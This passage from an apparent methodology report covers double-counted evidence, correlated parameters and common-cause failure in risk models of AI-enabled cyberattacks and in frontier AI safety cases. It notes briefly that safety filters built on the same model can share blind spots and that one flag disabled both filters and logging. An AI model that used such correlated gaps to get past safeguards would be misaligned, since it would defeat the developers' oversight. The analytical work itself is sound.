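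If the modeller then reads a newspaper article based on the same report and treats it as new evidence, they multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16:9, or 64 per cent. Counting a government bulletin that repeats the report in the same way raises the odds to 64:9, or 88 per cent, although all the evidence comes from one report that justified 31 per cent.

Double counting can make a risk look too small as easily as too large. If the company had reported finding no such use, and that report had a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the probability should have fallen from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Counting the report three times would have lowered it to 0.2 per cent.

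Counting evidence twice also makes ranges too narrow. For step 1, ten attempts give an interval of 0.26 to 0.88. This includes 0.31, the point at which expected damage reaches the regulator's limit, so the test leaves the decision open. Counting the test twice turns it into 12 entries in 20 attempts and narrows the interval to 0.36 to 0.81. Because this interval excludes 0.31, a regulator would wrongly conclude that the test had settled the decision.

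Formulas for combining arguments have the same weakness. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, propose one for claims with two independent lines of support. In their example, engineers claim that a system is fit for use because it passed its tests and they verified it mathematically. If either line would fully establish the claim, and their confidence is 0.75 in one and 0.5 in the other, confidence in the claim is 1 − (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.875. But if both lines rely on the same written specification, an error in it could undermine both, so 0.875 is too high. If the weaker line only repeats part of the stronger one, confidence in the claim should stay at 0.75.

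### An experiment on noticing repetition

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the economists Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people at the University of Bonn could spot repeated evidence when told where it came from. They asked participants, mostly students, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy.

Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group of participants saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can calculate the other three from the averages. The instructions explained how the averages were calculated, and participants had to calculate some themselves before they could begin.

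In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which have a higher mean, 9.88, because A's estimate of 12 contributes to all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, each time in the direction that double counting would produce.

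The true number in that task was 10, so the participants who double counted came closer to it by luck. Double counting made answers move too far with A's estimate, but it did not push them in one direction on average, because A's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. The second group earned about €2.70 less, almost half of the average payment for accuracy.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale from 0 (corrected fully for the repetition) to 1 (simply averaged the four numbers). The median score was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other group. Most participants scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payment made participants spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error.

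Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, and came back when Enke and Zimmermann showed participants more messages based on the same two estimates, although the calculation was no harder. It shrank when participants switched between the two set-ups from task to task, which made them pay attention to the difference. A hint to think carefully about how the averages arose reduced the error about as much.

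The participants were students working on an artificial problem, and professional modellers may be more alert. However, the students knew exactly where every number came from, which readers of a risk model seldom do. Enke and Zimmermann also tested people with real newspaper reports about forecasts of German economic growth. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and published its own at the same time, and readers again appeared to count its view twice. An auditor should therefore map where the evidence came from before judging how much there is, rather than rely on noticing repetition while reading.

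### Where repetition comes from

The simplest case is one study that reaches the model through several reports. In the invented model, for example, a bulletin and a newspaper both repeated the company's figure. The *Reactor Safety Study* contains an extreme example. Lewis and colleagues found that about thirty pages of its main report, on failures with a common cause, reappeared word for word in Appendix XI without attribution, and that Appendix IV cited both. They did not suggest that this changed any of the study's numbers. But a reader who looked up only the references would have thought that two discussions supported the point, and would have had to compare the pages to discover that they were the same.

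Several studies can also use the same dataset. Suppose two research teams analyse the same police database by different methods and both find that criminal groups make about 5 attempts a year. Their agreement is good evidence that the choice of method matters little, but not that the police recorded every attempt. If the police missed half, both estimates are about half the true number. Shared data is harder to spot than a repeated report because the studies have different authors, titles and results.

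The same evidence can enter a model twice, first through the starting estimate and again as an update. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) illustrates this with a detective who finds an expensive earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and names a rich visitor as the most likely killer. The detective would be wrong to become more certain after considering the same earring and hair again. Modellers could easily make this mistake with the five experts in D-3, who had read the laboratory report, D-2, before they estimated step 2. If the modellers started from the experts' estimates and then adjusted them in light of D-2, they would count the report twice.

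A single benchmark may set several parameters. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of cyberattack models in which experts estimate many parameters from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are the main indicators of AI ability. Modellers can use one benchmark for two parameters, but it is a mistake to present the two estimates as separate checks of AI ability or to let them vary independently in a simulation. If the benchmark makes AI look better than it is, so that the chances of steps 1 and 2 are each 20 per cent too high, expected damage is 44 per cent too high. Abilities at different steps may also be related for other reasons, which is a separate problem for the model's structure.

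Experts who read the same papers are another common source of repetition. Jackson and colleagues note that experts need data from evaluations or real incidents before they can give informed estimates. An expert estimate and a benchmark score may therefore appear as separate entries with different labels in a register and still rest partly on the same test. Whole risk models can also share evidence. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions reach similar results, which is reasonable if the models also have different inputs. Models with different structures can agree because of a shared error if they take their parameters from the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

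Double counting is least obvious when it involves judgments about a source's reliability. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities on Monday and again on Tuesday, and tells Alice his results. The experiments are independent, but Alice does not fully trust Bob. Her uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each day's result separately by the usual rule and then combines them, but 0.449 if she combines them first and discounts once. The first figure is too low because the usual rule mixes Alice's evidence about Bob into each discounted result, so combining them counts that evidence twice. A modeller who rates a laboratory's reliability and applies the rating separately to two of its reports can make the same mistake.

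### Tracing shared origins

To find evidence that has been counted twice, an auditor starts by diagramming the sources of every item that supports a claim. The claim goes at the top, with lines down to the reports that support it, from those to the studies behind them, and from the studies to the original observations. The auditor needs to trace every branch, including what the experts read before they answered, whereas checking a citation requires following only the branch that leads to the cited figure.

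The next step is to look for ancestors that more than one path reaches. In a strict version of this test, users of subjective logic write out the whole calculation and check that each link in the network appears only once. A calculation that passes is said to be in canonical form. If a link appears twice, the calculation counts the evidence behind it twice.

Some networks cannot be put in this form because their links run in a circle. For example, a security company might base its estimate partly on a government bulletin, while the next edition of the bulletin relies on the company. Analysts can break the circle by deleting a link, but Škorić and colleagues object that this discards real information, since each organisation may also have its own data. An auditor can often avoid the problem by giving each edition a separate, dated entry, because an edition can draw only on earlier ones.

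### Measuring overlap

When a claim rests on several long reports, the diagram may be too tangled to judge by eye. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they summarise many reviews that cite some of the same trials. Pieper (2014) found that only 53.3 per cent of such summaries mentioned this overlap, and then developed a measure of it called the corrected covered area.

To calculate it, the auditor makes a table with a row for each study and a column for each report, and marks which reports cite which studies. If there are *N* marks, *r* different studies and *c* reports, then

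corrected covered area = (*N* − *r*)/(*rc* − *r*).

The numerator is the number of repeat citations, excluding the first citation of each study. The denominator is the largest possible number of repeats, which assumes that every report cites every study. The result is 0 if the reports share no studies and 100 per cent if they all cite the same ones. Researchers commonly describe an overlap above 15 per cent as very high.

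Suppose four reports support a claim and together cite 10 different studies 22 times. That makes 22 − 10 = 12 repeats. If every report cited every study, there would be 40 − 10 = 30 repeats, so the overlap is 12/30, or 40 per cent. The four reports provide much less evidence than four with no studies in common would, but the overlap figure does not show which reports share studies.

Bracchiglione, who studies overlap in medical reviews, suggests that calculating the measure for each pair of reports may show the overlap more fully. For example, reports A and B might each cite studies 1 to 7, report C studies 1 to 5, and report D studies 8 to 10.

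| Pair of reports | Citations | Different studies | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 | 7 | 100% |
| A and C | 12 | 7 | 71% |
| B and C | 12 | 7 | 71% |
| D and A | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| D and B | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| D and C | 8 | 8 | 0% |

Reports A, B and C are close to being one body of evidence, and D looks like a second. If D disagreed with the other three, a modeller who counted reports instead of origins would see a three-to-one majority rather than an even split.

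The score also depends on how the auditor builds the table, as Bracchiglione and others have found. Suppose studies 8, 9 and 10 are new analyses of the data from study 1. If the table has a row for each dataset instead of each study, it has 7 rows and 20 marks, the overlap rises from 40 to 62 per cent, and D is no longer independent of the others. For a risk model, rows should therefore represent original data wherever the auditor can identify them.

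The measure gives every study the same weight, so a survey of sixteen people counts as much as a database of thousands of attacks. It is most useful for choosing which reports to read side by side. Finding out how double counting affects the model's result requires a different test.

### Removing one source at a time

To see how much a claim depends on each source, the auditor removes one source, recalculates the probability and puts the source back before removing the next. This works only if the auditor also removes everything derived from that source. In the earlier example, a company report counted three times raised a probability from 10 to 88 per cent. If the auditor removes only the newspaper article, the probability falls to 64 per cent, and the claim still seems to be supported without it. If the auditor removes the company's report and both documents that repeated it, the probability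 returns to 10 per cent.

Removing one entry at a time makes a claim look most robust when its evidence is most repeated, because the other copies still support it. The auditor therefore needs the ancestry diagram before removing anything. If a source contributed only part of a derived item, such as an expert's estimate, the auditor can ask the expert what the estimate would have been without that source, or recalculate with a range of plausible answers.

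### Merging, conditioning and discounting

If several items contain the same information, the modellers should merge them into one piece of evidence. The company's report becomes the support for the claim, and the article and bulletin stay in the register as copies, linked to the report. That way, a colleague who finds the bulletin next year won't add it as new evidence.

Merging is too severe when a later source added something. Suppose the agency that published the bulletin first made inquiries of its own. The modellers then have to ask how much the bulletin adds for someone who has already read the company's report. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, and a claim H, the rule is

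P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H).

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given both the claim and the first piece. Suppose that, once the company had published, the agency had a 90 per cent chance of repeating a correct figure and a 60 per cent chance of repeating a wrong one. The bulletin's likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the two documents together have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 = 6. The probability of the claim rises from 10 to 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the company's report alone and 64 per cent if the modellers had treated the bulletin as independent. If the agency repeated such figures without checking them, the bulletin's ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 31 per cent.

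If modellers know that sources share information but cannot separate out the shared part, they can discount the sources instead. In evidence-based subjective logic, an analyst can multiply the amount of evidence behind an opinion by any factor without changing the ratio of belief to disbelief. For example, giving each of three copies of the laboratory test a weight of one third returns the uncertainty to 0.17, the same as for a single copy.

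For a panel of experts, there is a simple formula for the size of the discount. Suppose each of *n* experts makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

For independent experts it would be σ²/*n*. Comparing the two shows that the panel is worth as much as

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The five in D-3 would count as about 1.7. Doubling the size of the panel therefore adds almost nothing, and with this correlation no panel, however large, can count as more than two. Two experts who relied on entirely separate evidence would be worth more than a hundred who had read the same papers.

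Modellers usually guess the correlation, because estimating it would take many questions with known answers, so it makes sense to try several values. With a correlation of 0.2, ten experts count as 3.6 independent ones, and with 0.8 they count as 1.2. The correlation between several profiles of one language model is probably near the upper end of this range.

This discount widens the range around an estimate but doesn't move its centre. If the paper that all ten experts read was wrong, their average is still wrong, and the only remedy is to check the paper or find someone who relied on other evidence.

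Modellers can also overcorrect. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the network test with the same practice networks but new volunteers. Any flaw in the networks would affect both tests, so their results are not fully independent. But the second test also shows whether the first group of volunteers was unusual, and merging the two tests into one would lose that information.

### A baseline that already includes AI

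Double counting can arise in a model's arithmetic even when every source is different. The invented model takes a baseline of $200 million of damage a year and multiplies it by 4.8 to account for AI, giving $960 million. This assumes that the baseline includes no effect of AI. If it does include one, the model counts that effect twice.

Suppose an auditor discovers that attackers who used AI caused $40 million of the $200 million annual baseline damage, or 20 per cent, and that investigators had failed to record their use of AI. The damage from attacks without AI is then $160 million a year. Multiplying that by 4.8 gives $768 million. The original estimate of $960 million was 25 per cent too high because it included AI's effect in both the baseline and the multiplier.

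Subtracting the whole $40 million may remove too much, since an attack in which criminals used AI might have happened without it. If half of that damage would have occurred anyway, the proper baseline is $180 million and the result is $864 million. The modellers need to know what the attackers would have done without AI, which is harder to establish than whether they used it.

The correction also depends on how the modellers got the values in the AI column. If they estimated a multiplier of 4.8 from other evidence and applied it to the baseline, the calculation above is right. If they measured the values with AI directly, the $960 million does not change, and a baseline of $160 million raises the multiplier to 6. The invented model mixes the two methods. The modellers took the 0.6 for step 1 from the volunteers who used AI, so a faulty baseline does not affect it. But they got 8 attempts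 a year by adding 60 per cent to the baseline's 5, so any AI-assisted attempts among those 5 also inflate the 8. An auditor can tell which numbers to change only if the register records how the modellers derived them.

In this example the error does not change the regulator's decision, because $768 million is still over the $500 million limit. If the multiplier stays at 4.8, AI-assisted attacks would have to make up about 48 per cent of the baseline to bring the result below the limit. That could happen within a few years if modellers keep updating the baseline with recent attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest that, as data on attacks without AI become scarce, the only way to estimate uplift may be to run studies with recruited participants. Modellers can delay the problem by using a baseline from years before capable AI was widely available, but they then have to adjust for everything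 else that has changed, including companies' defences.

### Using the same data to build and test a model

Modellers often calibrate, or tune, a model by choosing the values of uncertain parameters that best fit past data. Climate scientists do this with the cooling effect of aerosols, small particles in the air whose influence on clouds is poorly understood. Researchers disagree about whether a good fit to those data can also count as evidence that the model is right, or whether that would be double counting.

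Many climate scientists have said that calibrating a model and testing it require separate data. According to a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, if scientists tune a model to reproduce a quantity, its agreement with that quantity cannot build confidence in the model.

Steele and Werndl argue that this rule does not follow from standard probability theory. Suppose two climate models each have four versions with different parameter values, and all four versions of a model are equally plausible before considering the observed temperatures. The table gives invented probabilities of those temperatures under each version.

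| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The temperatures calibrate each model by favouring its version 1. They also confirm the first model over the second by 0.20 to 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 4. Both results come from a single use of the data. Multiplying by 4 for the calibration and by 4 again for the confirmation, giving 16, would count the same evidence twice. Steele and Werndl agree that this is wrong, and note a warning by Frame and colleagues that scientists may do it unknowingly if past temperatures have already shaped their starting probabilities.

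The comparison uses each model's average fit across all its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand, not just its best fit. A model flexible enough to fit almost anything gets little credit for fitting the actual data, because most of its versions fit badly.

Steele and Werndl find an example of published research that used the same data twice. Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included natural influences with models that included only human ones, using temperature records from the past two and a half centuries. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences. Harvey and Kaufmann also used these records to halve the range of likely values for the aerosol effect. A strict rule against using data twice would have required separate records, but Steele and Werndl consider their reasoning sound on this point.

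The philosopher John Worrall argues more narrowly that when scientists use data to choose a specific version of a general theory they already accept, the data support that version but not the general theory. Steele and Werndl reply that data cannot add support to a theory scientists already fully accept, but that when two general theories are still competing, such data can favour one of them. Frisch (2014) also defends part of the scientists' intuition in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, which sets out conditions under which a successful prediction confirms a model more than a fit to data its builders already had.

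Steele and Werndl have since qualified their position. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they argue that cross-validation supports parts of the rule against double counting. Cross-validation means fitting a model to some of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different divisions. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the common intuitions about separate data "too crude" and conclude that the rule needs either a narrower scope or more complicated wording, depending on the theory of confirmation used.

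Accounts also differ on how much tuning takes place. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, disputed an article's claim that nearly every model had been calibrated "precisely" to twentieth-century records. In a large international set of simulations, the warming trend for that century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far too wide a spread for precise tuning. The developers of one model had adjusted it to avoid a warming of 7 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but this only ruled out an implausible value and did not fit the model exactly to a record.

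Steele and Werndl have the better argument in principle, but their calculation requires modellers to list the possible versions of the model and say how plausible each is before looking at the data. Modellers who adjust parameters by hand until the output looks right have no such list, so they cannot calculate the average fit and may be impressed by the best fit. Setting some data aside is a sensible precaution for them.

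Suppose that, in the invented cyberattack model, insurers' records show $200 million of damage a year without AI, and the modellers choose 20 criminal groups because that number makes the baseline match the records. If they had no idea beforehand how many groups there were, the match is no evidence for the model's 0.05 chance that an attempt succeeds, because a model with a 0.01 chance could match the same records by assuming 100 groups.

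But if police had already established that there were between 15 and 25 groups, the insurers' records would count against the rival model, which cannot reach $200 million with so few. The modellers could then properly use the records both to choose 20 groups and to prefer their model to the rival, but they could not count a trade magazine's reprint of the insurers' total as further evidence.

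## Testing whether steps and scenarios are independent

Modellers can take every number from a separate, sound source and still combine the numbers wrongly. In the invented cyberattack model, they multiply 0.6 for step 1 (entering a company's network), 0.4 for step 2 (taking over key systems unnoticed) and 0.5 for step 3 (halting the company's work). Multiplying is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. It is also correct if each number is the chance of success for attackers who have completed the earlier steps. The register lists the numbers as conditional in this way, but it is hard to keep the condition in mind when answering a question, even if the question states it.

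### Abilities that rise together

Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and they consider this assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Jackson and colleagues don't measure how strongly such abilities are correlated. Checking every possible link soon becomes impractical, because *n* parameters form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

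Suppose that the AI system in the invented model is unreleased, and the modellers think it equally likely to be strong or weak.

| | Strong AI | Weak AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of step 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of step 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of passing both | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Expected damage per year | $2.52 billion | $120 million | $1.32 billion |

The averages for the two steps are still 0.6 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.24. But the chance of passing both is 0.33, so expected damage is $1.32 billion a year instead of $960 million.

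The difference arises because a successful entry is evidence that the AI is strong. It raises the probability of a strong AI from 0.5 to 0.75, so the chance of step 2 becomes 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55. An expert asked about attackers who have "already entered" the network should answer 0.55, but one who pictures an average AI system will answer 0.4. Both were asked the same question, so an auditor needs their recorded reasons to tell which of them accounted for the successful entry.

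Assuming independence also distorts the range of results. A simulation that draws the two steps separately will often combine a strong step 1 with a weak step 2, which cannot happen here. It would give a 25 per cent chance that expected damage exceeds $2 billion, when the real chance is 50 per cent.

Murray and colleagues avoid much of this problem. They ask for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, and they fix the AI's ability by naming the hardest benchmark task it can solve. However, they acknowledge that they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although better odds would probably attract more of them. If a strong AI attracted 30 criminal groups and a weak one 20, the average number of groups would still be 25, but expected damage would rise again, from $1.32 billion to $1.56 billion.

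Modellers can look for dependence by testing several existing AI systems on tasks from both steps. They multiply each system's two success rates, average the products, and compare the result with the product of the two averages. In the example, these figures are 0.33 and 0.24. Testing one system many times would not reveal the dependence, because the system's strength is the same every time. If existing systems differ from one another more than the plausible versions of the next system do, which they may, the comparison overstates the correction needed.

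The steps can also be linked through the victim, since a company that neglects its defences is probably easier to attack at every stage. A laboratory could test this by starting volunteers inside all ten practice networks, including the four they had failed to enter, and checking whether step 2 is harder in those four. With only ten networks, the test would detect only a very strong link.

### Common-cause failure

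Nuclear engineers face this problem with backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that common-cause failures can defeat the purpose of having backups. At Browns Ferry, for example, the last four working relief valves all stopped working when their shared air supply ran out.

The simplest way to estimate the danger is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, β, that strike every component in the group at once. If each of two backups fails with probability *Q*, the chance that both fail is approximately

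[(1 − β)*Q*]² + β*Q*.

Suppose each of two backups fails 1 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the formula gives 0.0081 per cent from separate failures and 0.1 per cent from shared ones. The total is about 0.11 per cent, or about eleven times the figure for independent failures. Adding a third backup of the same kind lowers the total only to about 0.10 per cent, because a shared failure disables all three.

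The beta-factor model leaves out events in which two of three components fail. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook, plant owners have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, though it remains useful when data are scarce. The agency's own plant models use alpha factors, which analysts calculate by counting past failure events. If 100 recorded events in a group of three pumps consist of 95 involving one pump, 3 involving two and 2 involving all three, the alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

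AI developers who rely on several safeguards face the same question. Two filters that each miss 1 per cent of harmful requests would together miss 0.01 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But if a developer built both from the same language model, or trained them on the same examples, wording that gets past one will often get past the other. Measuring β on ordinary traffic would probably give too low a figure, because attackers look for wording that gets past all the safeguards. A safeguard can also fail for the same reason as the system meant to detect its failure. For example, the flag that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters on contractor traffic also turned off logging.

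### The control rods in the Reactor Safety Study

Lewis and colleagues found the treatment of common-cause failures in the *Reactor Safety Study* inadequate, and one calculation drew especially sharp criticism. In it, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times.

The team calculated a lower bound of one in a trillion by treating the rod failures as independent. It calculated an upper bound of one in a million by assuming that all the rods fail in 1 per cent of the cases where one does, which is in effect a beta factor of 0.01. It then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

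Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the lower bound was absurdly low and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the two bounds is about one in two million. The lower bound, which nobody believed, had pulled the team's answer down to one 500th of that.

Some operating experience was also available by the time of the review. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, staff had found the emergency shutdown system out of action. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Allowing for the time such a fault would go unnoticed between monthly tests, they estimated that the system would fail about 6 times in every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's figure. A single event is weak evidence, but this one was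 the failure of a whole shutdown system, so the estimate covers failures from causes that its parts shared.

The group's advice to give bounds where data are inadequate also applied here. The group added that the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful and that analysts should carry them through the rest of the calculation.

The group also objected that the study considered shared causes mainly within accident sequences it had selected for other reasons, although a fire or an earthquake could set off a sequence it had dropped as too unlikely. Lewis and colleagues therefore thought that protection should start with the causes, and listed eight, including fires, floods, human error and massive electrical failure. A cyberattack modeller could list similar causes, such as a leaked collection of passwords or a faulty security update, and mark every step and safeguard that each would affect.

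### Harms and failures counted twice

Modellers who add up several scenarios can count the same harm more than once. Suppose one scenario covers attacks on hospitals, with $300 million of expected damage a year, and another covers attacks that use stolen passwords, with $400 million. If $150 million of each figure comes from attacks that use stolen passwords against hospitals, the total is $550 million, not $700 million.

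These scenarios overlap because one is defined by its target and the other by its method. Murray and colleagues define every scenario by actor, target and type of attack, which makes an overlap easier to see. An auditor can also take a sample of reported attacks and assign each to the scenarios it fits. If an attack fits two scenarios, adding their damage together may count some of it twice.

Alternative routes within one scenario need similar care. Suppose attackers have a 0.6 chance of entering a network and can then take either of two routes to its key systems, each with a 0.5 chance of success.

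| How the modeller combines the routes | Chance of reaching the key systems |
|---|---|
| Attackers can try both, and the modeller counts entry once | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45 |
| Attackers can try both, but the modeller treats the two full paths as independent | 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51 |
| Attackers must choose one route | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

The 0.51 is wrong because it was calculated as if attackers had two separate chances to enter the network. Murray and colleagues prevent this by calculating shared steps once. They have a separate rule for routes that exclude each other, as when a thief who has started smuggling data out one way cannot risk exposure by trying another. If the same defence blocks both routes, the chance falls below 0.45. This kind of dependence makes attackers more likely to pass every step in a chain, but makes it less likely that at least one of several alternatives works.

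The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that some of its plant models included the same emergency generators in several overlapping common-cause groups. Modellers had done this to avoid underestimating shared failures, but the duplicate groups could count the same failures twice and produce overestimates. The handbook now says that interchangeable components at a single-unit plant should belong to only one group.

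Repeated steps make a risk look too small. Suppose a colleague adds the step "avoid the company's monitoring" to the invented model and gives it a probability of 0.5. Step 2 already requires attackers to take over the systems *unnoticed*, so the model counts the same obstacle twice. Expected damage falls from $960 million to $480 million, just below the regulator's $500 million limit, even though the evidence about the risk hasn't changed.

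Murray and colleagues say modellers should leave out any step that fails in the same ways as an earlier one. Modellers should also leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary, and steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. Murray and colleagues split a step only until an expert can estimate it and the parts capture the different ways AI could help. If there are data on how often the whole step succeeds but none on how it succeeds, they prefer to leave it whole.

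An auditor can apply the main rule by listing what would stop an attacker at each step. If "security staff notice the intruder" appears under two steps, the modellers have to show that these are different chances of being noticed, such as one during entry and another during the theft of data.

### Why thorough safety cases can look weaker

Assuming independence tends to understate the danger when applied to a chain of attack steps, but to understate the safety when applied to the claims in a safety case. The attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the safety case requires every claim to be true. If the steps or claims are positively correlated, the chance that all of them hold is higher than independence implies.

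Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the system down within one more. For illustration, they set confidence in the three steps at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

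Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Bloomfield and Rushby. The product method, which is valid if the claims are independent, multiplies the confidences and gives 0.43. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total doubt from 1. The doubts here are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so it gives 0.3. When they included doubts about the four side claims that hold the argument together, the product method gave 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

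The three parts are unlikely to be independent. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the same people and budget may support all of them, and the decision to shut the system down depends on what the monitoring finds. If the parts tended to succeed or fail together, confidence in all three could be as high as 0.6, the level of the weakest. Their paper lists independence among the assumptions behind the sum-of-doubts bound, but the bound of 0.3 holds without it. Without the side claims, confidence therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the product of 0.43 is only one possible value in that range.

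Both methods also produce lower confidence when a case is more thorough. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95 per cent confidence in their small fragment would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven components. With 99 per cent confidence in each component, overall confidence is 93 per cent for seven components and 82 per cent for twenty. A developer who searches harder and writes down thirteen more necessary claims therefore gets a lower figure for the same system, because the shorter case implicitly treats those missing claims as certain.

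Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers to raise the result by a factor when a case proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite Graydon and Holloway's review of twelve more elaborate proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments. All twelve could produce implausible results when the reviewers altered the proposers' own examples.

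A regulator should therefore not rank developers by these scores, because that would reward whoever listed the fewest doubts. The calculation is more useful within a single case, where engineers can adjust the confidence in one claim and see how much the total changes. If the aim is to show that a risk is below some number, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making that number part of the claim and arguing for it explicitly. The developer could then support the claim with a risk model in which the links between steps can be inspected.

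### Comparing the remedies

Using conditional probabilities is the easiest correction. Replacing 0.4 with 0.55 for step 2 gives the right answer without lengthening the model, but it relies on experts to work out what success at an earlier step implies for later ones.

Modellers can make that reasoning visible by adding the AI's strength to the model as a shared variable. They estimate each step separately for a strong and a weak AI, then multiply the estimates within each case, as in the table at the start of this section. Murray and colleagues suggest doing the same for an attacker's skill, which affects many steps.

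A Bayesian network extends this to many variables. Each variable is a node, arrows show which variables directly influence which, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probabilities of the connected variables. After a successful entry, for instance, it would raise the probability of a strong AI to 0.75 and that of step 2 to 0.55, as calculated above. Jackson and colleagues value such networks for making causes explicit and for combining different kinds of evidence. But a standard network cannot contain loops, so it could not directly represent a cycle in which ransoms pay for further attacks.

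The tables also grow fast. A step influenced by two yes-or-no variables needs 4 probabilities, and one influenced by six needs 64. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network but link only some pairs of nodes to limit the computation required. They considered copulas, functions that link variables without changing each variable's own probabilities, but left them out for simplicity.

Modellers can bound the chance of passing both steps 1 and 2 without estimating how dependent the steps are. That chance cannot exceed 0.4, the smaller of the two steps' chances. If the modellers are confident that success at one step does not make success at the other less likely, they can also set a lower bound of 0.24, the product of the two chances.

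| Remedy | Numbers needed for steps 1 and 2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 2 | Experts may ignore the condition |
| Shared variable with two levels | 5 | Two levels may be too crude |
| Bayesian network | 5 for this example, many more for a full model | Large tables, no loops |
| Copula | 3, including one for the strength of the link | The link has no visible cause |
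| Bounds | 2 | The range may be too wide to settle a decision |

### Numbers that nobody can source

Every remedy except conditional probabilities and bounds adds parameters, and each new parameter needs support. Jackson and colleagues warn that the new parameters may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is rarely credible that experts can supply all the conditional probabilities a full network needs.

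Even the nuclear industry, which has a database of common-cause failures, has few recent events to add to it. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 such events at American plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. It also finds that alpha factors differ drastically between types of component, so borrowing a value from other equipment is risky. A cyberattack modeller who borrowed a beta factor of 0.1 from pumps would have even less reason to expect it to fit.

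The objection is a good argument against large networks filled with guesses, but it does not justify assuming independence. A modeller who multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 without conditioning has also set the link between the steps to zero, usually without a source. The register should list that choice as a bare assumption.

Modellers can often avoid estimating the link by calculating the bounds first. For steps 1 and 2, the range of 0.24 to 0.4 gives expected damage of $960 million to $1.6 billion a year, all above the $500 million limit, so on these inputs the regulator's decision doesn't depend on how closely the steps are related. If the limit were $1 billion, a chance of 0.25 instead of 0.24 would be enough to reach it. The modellers would then have good reason to add one shared variable for the AI's strength, and to look for evidence for it before adding any others.

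## Auditing evidence that cannot be published

An auditor who traces a number, searches for unstated assumptions or looks for repeated evidence has to read the sources. For many catastrophic risks, the most informative sources are confidential, often for good reasons.

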